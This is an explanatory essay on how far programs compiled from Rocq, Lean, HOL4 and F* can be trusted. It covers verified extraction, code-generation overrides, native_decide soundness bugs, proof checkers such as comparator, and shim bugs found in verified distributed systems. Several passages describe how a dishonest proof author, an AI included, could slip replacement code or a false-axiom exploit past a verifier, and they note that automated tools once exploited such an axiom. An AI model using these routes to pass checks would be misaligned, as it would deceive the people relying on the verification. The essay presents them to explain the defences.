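The developers' release announcement, *Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19*, adds that t must be closed (no undefined variables) and use no axioms. Arends also lists the hypothesis that the data types involved have no parameters. Rocq's general list type takes a parameter, the type of its elements, but a type declared only for lists of numbers meets this condition. The program that computes t can use any feature of Rocq internally, including functions that OCaml could not type.

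A second theorem states that OCaml code can safely call an extracted function if the function's inputs and output are first-order data and the OCaml types match. This rules out crashes like the one in assumes_pure. The guarantee doesn't extend to functions that take other functions as arguments, and the crash shows why it can't in general. It doesn't cover eucl_dev either, because one of its arguments is a proof. The practical advice is to put a first-order function at the boundary, such as one that takes any a and b and returns an error if b is zero.

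Verifying the pipeline didn't make the generated programs much slower. In the benchmark results that Arends reproduces, with optimisation on for both, the verified pipeline's program took about 10% less time than ordinary extraction's on a cryptographic hash, 18% less on a benchmark called binom, and 35% more on another called vs_hard.

The proof in MetaRocq's *Verified Extraction from Rocq to OCaml* (2022) does not cover the Malfunction and OCaml compilers, the OCaml runtime, the translation of infinite data structures, the generator for OCaml interface files, or several optional optimisations. One of these optimisations removes the wrapper around a value that has only one meaningful component. Ordinary extraction does this automatically for a number paired with a proof, so a user who wants the same data layout from verified extraction has to give up part of the guarantee. The underlying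 theory also assumes that evaluation in Rocq always terminates, which Rocq cannot prove about itself if it is consistent.

The plugin is still under development. Rocq (2026) lists version 1.0.0, published on 13 March 2026, and no packages that depend on it. The list leaves out private projects and finished applications, but if the plugin were widely used, some dependent packages would probably appear there.

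λ□ itself has spread further. *Peregrine*, a project presented at the TYPES conference in 2026, uses it as a common language between several proof assistants and several compilers. *Peregrine* (2026) describes front ends for Agda (another proof assistant), Lean and Rocq, and reports that the team has extracted working software from an Agda specification of a blockchain protocol. The middle of the pipeline is verified, as are some of the parts at either end, according to the Peregrine Project. A theorem that covers everything from definition to output is still a long-term hope.

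In Dima's experiment, Lean programs compiled through λ□ and the OCaml compiler ran about 2.5 times slower than with Lean's own compiler. Much of the difference came from arrays, which Lean can often update in place because it uses reference counting. The benchmarks were few and simple, so the factor may not hold for larger programs. Still, the slowdown gives Lean's developers a reason to keep their optimising compiler, even though that compiler adds so much to the TCB.

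### Checking the translation each time

Quotation, the first stage of the verified pipeline, remains unproved. If the plugin produces the wrong syntax tree, a theorem about that tree is no use. In *Misquoted No More*, Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues (2026) say they know of no proof assistant with a verified quotation procedure. Work on one for Rocq had made little progress in three years.

An alternative is to check each result. Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Œuf*, present a compiler from part of Rocq's language to x86 assembly that works this way. An unverified plugin turns a function such as max into a syntax tree, max_ast. A Rocq function called denote turns syntax trees back into functions. The user then asks Rocq to prove

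denote(max_ast) = max.

For a function this simple, Rocq only has to evaluate both sides and check that they match. If the plugin made a mistake, the proof fails and the user gets an error instead of a wrong program. This technique, called translation validation, proves that one particular translation is correct. *Pleasant Imperative Program Proofs with GallinaC* (2025) uses it for low-level programs without garbage collection.

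After this check, Œuf translates the tree into one of CompCert's internal languages, which CompCert compiles to assembly. Œuf's theorem also covers calls from C. It defines when a block of memory represents a Rocq value, and guarantees that the compiled version of a function f, given a representation of x, returns a representation of f(x). A programmer can therefore prove properties of the surrounding C code instead of trusting it. As a test, the team compiled a specification of the SHA-256 hash function and built a working checksum program around it.

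Œuf's prototype accepts only a small language. It rejects dependent types and user-defined data types, and the user has to rewrite recursive functions in a special form and prove that the new version matches the old. The Œuf compiler is itself written in Rocq and relies on Rocq's ordinary extraction to run. A bug in extraction could therefore still produce a bad binary, but only if it affected the compiler's own code in a way that damaged its output.

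CakeML, a functional language with a verified compiler, avoids that problem. In *Software Verification with ITPs Should Use Binary Code Extraction*, Kumar, Mullen and colleagues demonstrate the method in the proof assistant HOL4 with a program that counts how often each word occurs in a file. They define the function in the logic and prove that it meets its specification, in about 100 lines of proof. A tool then translates the function into a CakeML program and proves that the program computes the same thing. They then write and verify a short wrapper that reads the file and prints the answer. Finally, HOL4 runs the compiler inside the logic, which yields a theorem that the program compiles to a specific sequence of bytes. All of this happens inside the proof assistant, and the only step left is to write the bytes to a file.

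The resulting theorem is about machine code. It assumes, among other things, that the file exists and that the operating system has loaded the program correctly. It guarantees that the program terminates and prints the right counts, unless it runs out of memory and stops early.

| Route | What users still trust between the definition and the processor |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Rocq extraction | erasure, casts, simplification and printing; the OCaml compiler and runtime; every unverified caller |
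| Verified extraction | quotation; the Malfunction and OCaml compilers and the runtime; callers of functions outside the first-order theorem |
| Œuf | ordinary extraction and OCaml, to run the Œuf compiler; the assembler and linker; the C wrapper, unless someone verifies it |
| CakeML from HOL4 | the step that prints the bytes; a small C interface to the operating system and its compiler; the linker and loader |

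Every route also depends on the specification, the hardware and the proof assistant's kernel, which in HOL4 is about 4,000 lines of code. CakeML leaves the least to trust, but only with a verified wrapper, and a team with years of work in Rocq or Lean can't easily move to HOL4. Rocq users also have CertiCoq, a largely verified compiler to C. Korkut, Stark and Appel describe how it combines with CompCert and a verified garbage collector.

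Extraction from F* is unverified, even though F* is the language of EverCrypt, a cryptographic library whose code runs in Firefox and the Linux kernel. Andrici and colleagues want guarantees that hold even when the caller is hostile. Their new tool, SEIO*, checks a typing derivation for each program and then passes it to a verified code generator. Their example is a wrapper around an unverified AI agent. The wrapper reads a file, lets the agent edit it, reads the file again, and reports success only if a validation function accepts the change. The agent is a function with side effects that the caller supplies, like the f that crashed assumes_pure. The wrapper is safe from the agent because the F* model treats the agent as code that can read and write files, so the proof never assumes that the agent is pure.

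SEIO* satisfies the strongest robust-preservation condition that Abate and colleagues defined, so the wrapper's guarantees hold for any agent written in the target language. That language is small and its programs always terminate. F*'s general recursive functions are not yet supported.

Most projects still use ordinary extraction. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), for example, describes a workflow that builds complete programs around a core verified in Rocq, and it assumes that extraction preserves the core's meaning. The developers do test the finished program with random inputs, which could catch bugs in extraction or in the code around the core.

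One reason extractors have been left unverified is the effort of proving a compiler correct, which is falling quickly. Paraskevopoulou reports in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* that Claude Opus 4.6, with human guidance, wrote the entire correctness proof for one pass of CertiRocq (formerly CertiCoq). Human experts had needed several months for a closely related pass, though Claude could use their proof as a template. Andrici and colleagues also had Claude write many of their proofs. If verifying a pass takes days, leaving an extractor unverified for 20 years is harder to justify.

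### A flawed model faithfully compiled

Better extraction would not have helped with line-point zero-knowledge (LPZK), a protocol that lets one party prove a statement to another without revealing the witness, the secret information that makes the statement true. In 2023 Dittmer and colleagues published an implementation developed in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, and compiled to OCaml. They described it as high-assurance, with three machine-checked guarantees: an honest prover can always convince the verifier (completeness), nobody can convince an honest verifier of a false statement (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing about the witness (zero knowledge).

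Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl (2025), in *Who Verifies the Verifiers?*, show that two of the three guarantees fail. The soundness proof was wrong, and they found an attack that makes honest verifiers accept false statements. The definition of zero knowledge was also too weak for the kind of protocol involved, so a verifier could recover the witness even though the program satisfied the definition. They also found a gap in the proof of zero knowledge for the 2022 protocol on which the EasyCrypt proof was based. This gap could let a malicious verifier learn the witness, depending on how one reads the protocol and its security claim.

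Oechsner and colleagues trace these faults to the model, the proofs and the protocol's original analysis, not to the translation into OCaml. A verified extractor would have compiled the same vulnerable protocol, with a proof that the binary matched it. Pereira, one of the people who found the flaws, had worked on the original proof as part of the team that wrote the 2023 implementation.

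## Code-generation overrides: replacing a definition with other code

Even a perfect extractor would translate definitions as written, and many definitions that work well in proofs are too inefficient to compute with. Rocq and Lean define a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number, which suits proofs by induction. But *Extract*, a chapter of the online Rocq textbook Software Foundations, points out that the number 7 then becomes an OCaml data structure seven pointers deep. A million becomes a chain of a million cells, and adding two numbers means walking along one of their chains. Similarly, if a string is a list of characters, a program has to step past 999 of them to read the thousandth.

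Lean avoids this by attaching fast code to its built-in natural numbers. A copy of the type with the same definition and a different name would be mathematically equivalent but would not have that code. In *Trusting native_decide*, a forum discussion that Voss (2025) began, Mario Carneiro, who develops an independent checker for Lean proofs, said that such a copy would be extremely slow even in Lean's kernel, because it would work in unary.

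### What the author of an override must guarantee

For the theorems to remain true of a program that uses an override, the fast code has to agree with the slow definition everywhere:

fast(x) = slow(x) for every x.

If the override also changes how the machine stores the data, the obligation becomes the data-refinement equation from the one-byte counter example. The systems differ in how users write overrides, but nearly all of them leave this obligation to whoever writes the override.

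| Override | What it does | Who establishes that the replacement is right |
|---|---|---|
| Extract Constant (Rocq) | runs OCaml code supplied by the user in place of a definition | the user |
| Extract Inductive (Rocq) | stores a Rocq data type as an existing OCaml type | the user |
| code_printing (Isabelle) | prints target-language code supplied by the user for a constant or type | the user |
| extern (Lean) | calls a function written in C | the author of the override |
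| implemented_by (Lean) | calls another Lean function | the author of the override |
| csimp (Lean) | calls another Lean function | the kernel, which checks a proof that the two are equal |

Rocq checks little of what a user writes in an Extract Inductive command. To use OCaml's booleans, the user names the OCaml type and then lists "true" and "false" in the order Rocq declares its own two values. If the user reverses them, the program still compiles, but every test in it takes the wrong branch.

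Lean's implemented_by is for fast code that cannot be expressed in Lean's logic. In the documentation's example, the replacement for a function that compares two arrays first checks whether both are at the same memory address. If they are, it returns "true" without reading any elements. The logic has no memory addresses, so nobody can prove this step correct inside Lean. The documentation states that Lean does not check the replacement, and it recommends csimp as the safer choice where it works.

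A programmer using csimp proves a theorem that two functions are equal, and the compiler then replaces one with the other. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Lean's developers rewrote "and", "or" and "not" in a form that the kernel evaluates much faster but the compiler does not support. They used csimp to make the compiler use the old definitions, so the compiled programs stayed the same. A csimp theorem affects only code compiled after it, and Lean's documentation warns that earlier code may still call the slow version.

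Even csimp guarantees less than it appears to, because its proof can depend on any axiom, including the one that stands for an unfinished proof. Isabelle users can often avoid code_printing by proving a faster equation for the code generator, which is similar to using csimp.

### Natural numbers as 63-bit integers

It is tempting to speed up Rocq's natural numbers by mapping them to int, OCaml's ordinary integer type. The user writes an Extract Inductive command that represents zero as 0 and the successor as adding one. The command also replaces pattern matching with a short OCaml function that runs the zero case if n is 0 and otherwise passes n − 1 to the successor case. Further commands map addition, subtraction and other operations to OCaml's operators.

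On a 64-bit machine, an int has 63 bits because OCaml uses the remaining bit to tell integers from pointers. The largest int, max_int, is 2⁶² − 1, or 4,611,686,018,427,387,903, and adding 1 to it gives −2⁶². Rocq users can prove that n < n + 1 for every natural number n, but this is false in the extracted program when n is max_int. Multiplication overflows with much smaller numbers. The square of 2,147,483,648 is 2⁶², but OCaml returns −2⁶².

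The program can give wrong results for small numbers too. Rocq's natural numbers can't be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0, but if the user maps subtraction directly to OCaml's minus sign, the program computes −2. A recursive function that counts down from this result to 0 stops at once in the model, but in the program it starts at −2 and reaches 0 only after passing the smallest int and wrapping around to the largest. This takes 2⁶³ − 2 steps, or about 292 years at a billion steps per second, if the program doesn't run out of memory first. The user can prevent this by replacing negative results with 0, but an int still can't hold 2⁶², whatever operators the user chooses.

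*Software Foundations* tries a more cautious approach that leaves Rocq's own numbers alone. It introduces int as a new type about which Rocq knows nothing, together with a function Abs that gives the mathematical integer each int stands for. Axioms then describe OCaml's comparisons, for example:

a < b in OCaml exactly when Abs(a) < Abs(b).

This is true of OCaml, and such axioms are enough to verify sorting and search trees, which compare numbers but never add them. The textbook's search tree is also fast when compiled to native code, inserting and looking up a million random integers in about half a second.

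The textbook then shows why the same trick fails for addition. The obvious axiom would be:

a + b = c in OCaml exactly when Abs(a) + Abs(b) = Abs(c).

If a and b are both max_int, the axiom implies that their OCaml sum represents 2⁶³ − 2, but OCaml returns −2. Rocq gives no warning, and nobody can derive a contradiction from the axiom inside Rocq, because the axiom would be true if int were the unbounded integers. The resulting proofs are valid, but they are about a different int from OCaml's.

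Some alternatives handle overflow correctly. Rocq has binary integers of unlimited size, whose operations take time proportional to the number of digits. It also has a type that models 63-bit arithmetic exactly, including wraparound, but Software Foundations calls using it "painful" because every proof then has to deal with overflow. Lean's compiled programs switch to GMP, a C library for large integers, when a number gets too big for a machine word, so adding natural numbers never overflows. Those results are correct only if GMP is. Lean 4.34.0 requires GMP 6.3.0 or later because earlier versions contain bugs that can, in rare cases, make Lean produce unsound results.

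### A string slice and Fermat's Last Theorem

Lean treats strings much as it treats numbers. The Lean Language Reference describes a logical model, in which a string is an array of bytes, and a separate representation for compiled programs. Each optimised string operation has to match the model.

In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, described a mismatch between the logical definition of String.Pos.Raw.extract and its compiled code. The function takes a string and two positions and returns the text between them. The company's researchers found the bug while using an AI model, GPT-5.6, to test a new method of code review. They requested a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, far past the end of the string. By the logical definition, the result is the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire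 original string.

Lean stores small natural numbers inside a machine word and large ones as separate objects, so C code that receives a string position has to handle both cases. No real string is long enough to need the large case, so ordinary programs never ran that code, which is probably why the mistake lasted so long.

The researchers turned the disagreement into a contradiction with native evaluation, which means accepting a proposition as proved because compiled code returned "true". Lean's command for this is native_decide. Write t for the one-byte slice of the string "a truly marvelous proof" at the huge position. The argument has three steps:

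1. Lean's ordinary evaluator follows the logical definition and proves that t is the empty string.
2. Native evaluation compiles the question "is t equal to 'a truly marvelous proof'?", runs it and gets "true", so Lean accepts that as well.
3. It follows that the empty string equals a string that is not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, and the researchers chose Fermat's Last Theorem.

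Lean's editor displayed the blue check marks that indicate an accepted proof. The kernel worked correctly, since the conclusion does follow from the assumptions it received. Anyone who asked Lean to list the theorem's axioms could see the faulty assumption. The list contained the three standard axioms of Lean's logic (propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound) and the faulty one, flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1, which records that a compiled program had supplied part of the proof.

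The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. It also involved a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory problem about 90 minutes after the report, and it was merged at about the three-hour mark. The mismatch between model and code took five days to fix. Version 4.34.0, dated 14 September 2026, includes both fixes.

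For someone running a Lean program, the wrong slice matters more than the contradiction. A server might have let clients read one byte of a document at a time, with a proof that no reply was longer than one byte, yet a client who sent a huge position could have received the whole document. The proof would have needed no native evaluation, and its list of axioms would have looked normal.

### How Lean records native evaluation

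People accept the risk of native evaluation because the kernel is slow. For example, the command bv_decide proves facts about fixed-width machine integers by translating them into a logical formula and passing it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If no such values exist, the solver produces a certificate. Compiled Lean code checks the certificate, so users don't have to trust the solver. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, a discussion that GasStationManager (2025) began, the Lean developer Henrik Böving explains that certificates can be hundreds of megabytes, and that compiled code can be several orders of magnitude faster than the kernel's evaluation.

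A proof by native_decide originally depended on an axiom called ofReduceBool, which appeared in the proof's list of axioms. But Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, showed that a proof could avoid that axiom by calling the underlying mechanism directly. He wrote a program that reads a random byte and returns "true" if the byte is at least 128. He asked the kernel to confirm that the program returned false, and then that it returned true. Each check ran the program again, so both succeeded about a quarter of the time. When both succeeded, they produced a contradiction that Lean reported as depending on no axioms.

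Lean's developers responded by making every use of native evaluation depend on an axiom called trustCompiler. The axiom was meant only as a marker, but its first version asserted False, from which anything can be proved. Carneiro soon reported that automated tools were exploiting it, and the developers replaced it with a harmless statement.

Lean used this shared axiom through version 4.28. Anyone listing a theorem's axioms could see that some compiled program had contributed to the proof, but not which one or how many. For a while, the list could even omit trustCompiler because of a bug recorded in the Lean Language Reference.

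*Heads up* (Breitner 2026) describes a change in Lean 4.29, from March 2026, that introduced a separate axiom for each computation. Previously, the kernel called compiled code while checking a proof. Now the proof command compiles and runs the computation and, if the answer is "true", adds an axiom stating exactly that result. The axiom's name includes the theorem and the command, and users can click it in the editor to jump to where it was created. According to the Lean Language Reference, version 4.35 removed the old mechanism.

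Separate axioms are a clear improvement. Checkers without Lean's compiler could not process the old proofs because they could not run the computation. Now they can check everything else and report the axiom as an assumption, which someone can try to prove in the ordinary way. GasStationManager built an AI agent that does this, and it eventually replaced every native evaluation in the AI-written proofs he tested, including solutions to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. However, the evaluations were mostly small calculations. Böving points out that a full trace of a very large computation would be as hard for the kernel to process as the computation itself.

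### What comparator establishes

Listing axioms is enough when the author of a proof is honest. A dishonest author could also change what the notation in a theorem means, or add a theorem without having the kernel check it. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, is meant for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI systems.

Someone trustworthy first writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with its proof left blank. The other party submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, exports its contents and examines them outside. If it accepts the solution, then under the assumptions listed in Reservoir's *Comparator*, three things hold:

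- The solution proves the same statement as the challenge, including all the definitions that the statement uses.
- The proof uses no axioms beyond those on a permitted list.
- The Lean kernel accepts the proof.

With the usual list of three standard axioms, comparator would reject the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Adding a native-evaluation axiom to the list removes that protection, as Böving warns in *FRO's new verifier*, a discussion that Rute (2025) began. Böving reports that checking one proof that used Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, took 20 seconds on a single processor core. Users can also have several independently written kernels check the same proof, so that a bug in just one of them would not get a false theorem accepted.

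None of these checks covers compiled code. An override is an instruction to the compiler and doesn't affect the kernel's decision. In a three-line example from a 2023 discussion, Carneiro defines `six` as 6 and `zero` as 0, with an `implemented_by` override that makes compiled programs use `six` in place of `zero`. He then reads the element at index `zero` of the array `[1, 2, 3]`. Lean requires a proof that the index is smaller than 3, and Carneiro supplies one, since 0 < 3. Because of that proof, the compiled program doesn't check the index again, and it reads element 6 of a three-element array, which is memory that belongs to something else.

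That proof is sound and uses no native evaluation, so comparator should accept it. The same applies to more useful programs. An AI could write a sorting function, prove it correct and attach an override that replaces it with entirely different code when compiled. Comparator would correctly confirm the theorem, but a customer who ran the executable built from the same file would be running the replacement code.

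Reservoir's page for SafeVerify, a similar tool, lists implemented_by and extern among the things SafeVerify does not check, and suggests searching the source code for them. The search is worth doing, but it won't find bugs in the compiler. *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) reports that Lean compiled a 64-bit subtraction incorrectly. In the logic, subtracting 1 from 0 wraps around to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, but the compiled program returned 1. Irving's code contained no override, and he found the bug because his unit tests ran the compiled program.

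### Whose overrides to trust

Lean users disagree about how much these overrides should worry them. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objects that people who use native evaluation think they are trusting the compiler, but are really trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". Any library a proof imports can add overrides, any of which can affect the result. He concludes that the old trustCompiler axiom was useful only for checking that a proof didn't use it.

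Böving replies that the set is bounded for bv_decide, because its code uses only overrides from Lean's core library, which anyone can review and a great many programs use. Someone who trusts those overrides then has to trust only the compiler. The Lean Language Reference similarly describes the trusted code behind honest commands such as bv_decide as larger than the kernel but "still fixed and vetted".

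Carneiro answered with a file in which bv_decide appears to prove False. The file defines a value, lie, as false, then uses csimp to make the compiler treat lie as true. Instead of a proof, he gives a circular argument, which Lean accepts because he has marked it as unsafe. The csimp rule applies only within one part of the file, where he also redefines the bv_decide command to use the resulting contradiction. Afterwards, the axioms look just like those of an ordinary bv_decide proof, the printed definitions look normal, and a search for csimp rules finds none. The only evidence is in the compiler's intermediate code, where the program returns 1.

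This attack requires a malicious author, while Böving's argument assumes an honest one, so the attack doesn't refute him. It does show that in the Lean of that time, nobody could tell from the finished proof which kind of author had written it. The axioms introduced in version 4.29 help because each one states the result of its computation. A reader could see that the statement is false in a case as small as Carneiro's, but not when the certificate is hundreds of megabytes long. The axiom also doesn't list the overrides that ran.

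Barring overrides from native evaluation is impractical. Alex Meiburg suggested it in *idea*, a discussion he began in 2025, and Eric Wieser replied that Lean would then be unable to add natural numbers. Carneiro preferred to have a list of approved overrides and have Lean report any others. But the compiler kept no record of the csimp rules it had applied, so an outside tool could not reconstruct a list of them.

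Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, went further than Carneiro in *Type theory of lean 4*, a discussion that Cheval (2022) began. He wrote that he deeply regretted adding native evaluation, because Lean's compiler was new, complex and full of exploitable corner cases, and he feared somebody would announce a major theorem that rested on a compiler bug. Carneiro defended the feature against him. He thought different applications could reasonably accept different amounts of trust, as long as everyone was clear about what they were trusting. Another participant, Mac Malone, said native evaluation was useful for quick proofs about software.

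Mathematicians can easily avoid relying on overrides. Mathlib does not allow native evaluation, and its contributors find other proofs. People who run verified programs cannot avoid them, because the program uses the overrides every time it runs. In the discussion that Voss began, Carneiro says that trusting an executable from the ground up would require something like CakeML or CompCert, which he does not expect for Lean. Böving says the developers don't currently want to verify the compiler, because they would have to repair the proofs whenever they changed it. Lean programs therefore depend heavily on the core library's overrides being correct.

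### Fast arrays and an assumption about memory

Like the string bug, a bug in Array.foldl was in the core library. This function combines the elements of an array, for example by adding them up. cmlsharp (2025), in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, used it to sum the array [1, 2, 3] with a stopping position of 5, which is past the end. The logical definition treated the 5 as a 3 and returned 6, but the compiler's fast replacement returned 0.

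Böving posted a repair within an hour. It apparently kept the behaviour of the fast code and changed the logical definition to match, though changing the fast code instead would also have removed the contradiction. cmlsharp then looked at how other languages handle a stopping position past the end. They either raise an error or stop at the last element, whereas Lean now returned the starting total. By the next morning Claude Code, an AI coding tool, had found that the repaired version crashed with a segmentation fault if the starting position was also past the end.

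Rute (2025), in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, calls bad `implemented_by` overrides the most likely way for native evaluation to go wrong in practice, and adds that the developers fix them as soon as someone finds them. The array bug fits that description. The string bug was in Lean's runtime code, but it also required a position outside the data. A command like `bv_decide` is unlikely to trigger either bug because it has no reason to use such positions, but a program that accepts positions from untrusted users is more exposed. "Vetted" here means that many people have used the code and some have read it, which is a much weaker guarantee than a proof.

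cmlsharp suggested proving the fast array functions correct. One obstacle is that they store positions in machine words, so they work only if

the size of the array < the number of values a machine word can hold.

On a 64-bit machine, that limit is 2⁶⁴. No computer has enough memory to hold a larger array, and Lean's documentation guarantees that the condition holds. But nobody can prove it in Lean, and the discussion *Hybrid of `csimp` and `implemented_by`* (cmlsharp, 2025) calls it "unprovable but true". It is true of every array in a running program. However, Lean's logic allows arrays of any length, so Lean users can prove that an array with 2⁶⁴ elements exists, which makes the condition false in the logic as a statement about all arrays.

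His solution isolates the assumption. The programmer gives the fast function the size condition as an extra argument and proves that the function returns the same result as the slow one whenever the condition holds. A single unsafe line then supplies the condition without proof, and implemented_by attaches the resulting function to the slow one. The condition has to concern the specific array that the function receives. If the programmer assumed it of all arrays, the assumption would be false and could be used to prove anything, including that two different functions are equal.

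This reduces the trusted part from a whole function to one inequality about memory. It would also have exposed the foldl bug, since no proof could have shown that 6 equals 0 for an array of three elements. However, the proofs take work. cmlsharp completed one for Array.scanlM, which produces running totals from left to right, but found the right-to-left version harder because its fast code is less like its definition. Another user tried to do the same for foldl and soon gave up.

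## Foreign functions and the code around a verified core

An override replaces a definition that exists in the logic, so somebody could in principle prove the two agree. A function that reads from a network has no such definition, because its result depends on what other machines send, but a verified server must call such a function to be useful. A shim is the unproved code that connects a verified core to the network, disk or operating system, and many of the known bugs in verified systems are in shims.

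### Assumed specifications

To prove something about a program that calls outside code, a proof engineer declares the outside function without defining it and writes down, as an assumption, what it does. The linker adds the real function later. If P is the program, g the outside function and S the assumed specification, the theorem has this form:

For every g that satisfies S, P running with g meets its specification.

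The theorem applies to the deployed program only if the real g satisfies S. Nobody can prove that inside the proof assistant, which holds only the declaration of g.

*Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes verification with VST, a Rocq tool for proving C functions correct one at a time. A proof that a C function runs safely assumes that the functions it calls satisfy their contracts. If those functions belong to the same project, developers can prove their contracts too. The contracts usually remain assumptions if the functions belong to the operating system, or if they are OCaml functions called by a Rocq program such as CompCert.

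Some assumptions about outside functions are common and often false:

- The function is pure, meaning that it always returns the same result for the same arguments and changes nothing else.
- The function is total, meaning that it returns a result for every argument.
- A read returns a whole message.
- The call never fails.

Suppose a programmer declares a clock, now(), as a pure function, so that in the logic every call to it returns the same value. The program stores the time in start, sends a payment request, and tries again if now() − start exceeds 30 seconds. In the logic that difference is always 0, so Rocq or Lean will accept a proof that the program never sends a second request and no customer pays twice. When the program runs, the clock advances, and after 30 seconds the program sends the request again.

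A better model of the clock lets it return any time that isn't earlier than the last one. The less a proof engineer assumes about a foreign function, the more real implementations the theorem covers, but the more cases the proof must handle. A safe specification for a network read allows the function to return any part of the remaining data, or an error.

Making the assumptions easy to find also helps. Slides on Lean's website describe Anneal, a tool from a Google team that works with unsafe Rust, the part of Rust where the compiler doesn't guarantee memory safety. Programmers write Lean specifications in the comments of their Rust code. If an operation is opaque to the tool, they label its specification as an axiom, so a reviewer can search for the label.

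Sometimes the outside code is hostile or not yet written, so a proof can't sensibly assume anything about its behaviour. *Reasoning about External Calls* (Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues, 2025) relies instead on limits to what such code can reach. It uses object capabilities, a style of programming in which code can affect an object only if it holds the necessary reference. If a module never hands out the reference needed to withdraw money from an account, no outside call can empty the account. The paper presents a logic for proving such guarantees and proves that the logic is sound.

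### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The most thorough study of where these assumptions fail is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). It examined IronFleet and two systems written in Rocq and extracted to OCaml, Verdi and Chapar. Verdi keeps copies of a service on several servers using the Raft protocol. Chapar is a key-value store meant to be causally consistent, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause.

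The team read the source code and documentation, looking for assumptions that might be false. They ran the servers while a fuzzer (a program that generates unusual inputs and events) disturbed the network and file system. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs: 11 in shims, three in verification tools and two in specifications. (The paper's text also refers to four tool bugs, but its table and their slides list three.) They found none in the protocols, although they searched for protocol bugs specifically and spent more than eight months on the work.

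| System | What the developers relied on | What happened when it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi | one read returns a whole request | the server crashed |
| Verdi | arguments contain no spaces or line breaks | a client could smuggle in extra commands |
| Verdi | every log entry on disk is complete | the server crashed each time it tried to recover |
| Verdi | no crash occurs while the server replaces a snapshot | the server lost data |
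| Verdi | if a snapshot won't open, it doesn't exist | the server ignored saved data and gave wrong answers |
| Verdi | incoming packets fit the buffer | the server crashed |
| Verdi | packets can be any size | the server stopped answering clients |
| Verdi | the stack never runs out | the server crashed |
| Chapar | no packet arrives twice | clients saw effects without their causes |
| Chapar | every packet arrives | some clients never saw an update |
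| Chapar | a failed send leaves nothing behind | servers stored corrupted data |

The first bug in the table comes from a misunderstanding of TCP, the protocol that Verdi's clients use to reach the server. TCP delivers a stream of bytes and doesn't mark where one message ends and the next begins. If a client sends a 300-byte request, the server's first read may return only 200 bytes. Verdi's shim tried to decode the result of a single read as a complete request, and the decoder threw an exception when part of the request was missing. The fix is to buffer bytes until the whole request has arrived. Casual testing would probably miss this bug, because short messages on a quiet network usually arrive in one piece.

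The duplicate-packet bug in Chapar needs a longer sequence of events. Fonseca and colleagues built this test case, with each client on a different server:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name key, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name key-effect.
3. The network delivers a second copy of the packet that carried "NA".
4. Client C reads key-effect and gets "Reply", then reads key and gets "NA".

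Client C sees the reply but not the request that caused it. To prevent this, each update in Chapar carries a record of the earlier updates it depends on, and a server applies the update only after applying those. But the old packet passes this check because the server has already applied everything it depends on. The server then applies "NA" a second time and overwrites "Request".

Chapar's algorithm is correct on a network that never duplicates packets, but its shim connected the servers over UDP, which can duplicate them. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds as long as the network has the properties stated in their model. They were right about the theorem, but the shim's use of UDP meant that its condition was not met.

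Shims also rely on assumptions about libraries. When Chapar tried to send a message too large for a UDP packet, OCaml's library function failed but kept the beginning of the message in an internal buffer. That fragment could then combine with a later message to form a valid packet with contents no client had sent. The library's documentation didn't mention this behaviour, so even a careful programmer could easily have missed it.

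Three of the Verdi bugs appeared one after another when a server had been offline and needed to catch up. After missing about 200 requests, the server crashed because the update from the leader (the server that coordinates the others) didn't fit in its buffer. After it missed about 2,500, the update was too large for the leader to send. With both bugs fixed, the team tried a gap of more than 500,000 requests, and the leader ran out of stack memory.

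That last crash happened inside a function extracted from verified Rocq code. The function calls itself once for every missing entry, which is harmless in Rocq's logic because it has no stack limit. Fonseca and colleagues count the crash as a shim bug because the stack belongs to the runtime, but it could equally count as a failure of verified code to work on a real machine. IronFleet's developers did prove that their messages always fit in a packet, but they had to limit the size of the application's state to do so.

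IronFleet had problems in its specification and tools, but no shim bugs. The download contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The build tool read the verifier's summary but not the next message, which reported the crash. It therefore declared success and built the binary for any program, including one that asserted "false". A third tool bug made Dafny report no errors if the user interrupted verification partway through.

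The specification bug in IronFleet is that the server isn't required to recognise repeated requests. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, and if the server doesn't recognise the duplicate, it will perform the operation twice. IronFleet's server does recognise duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled duplicate detection by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about this and didn't consider it a bug. The other specification bug was an assertion in one of Chapar's example clients that tested the wrong variable and so could never fail.

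For comparison, the team sampled about 550 bug reports, covering one year, from four unverified distributed systems. Twelve concerned the protocol, with at least one in each system. The team warns against comparing totals, because these systems have many more features and users. Still, protocols are known to be hard to implement, so finding no protocol bugs in three implementations during an eight-month search is good evidence that the proofs worked.

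### The toolkit and the limits of the study

Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a testing toolkit called PK, which tests what the verified code relies on, not the verified code itself. Three small programs use Verdi's shim without the verified core and check that messages and the log on disk survive intact. A fuzzer sits between the program and the operating system, where it duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail. Other tests check that the verification tools reject input that should fail.

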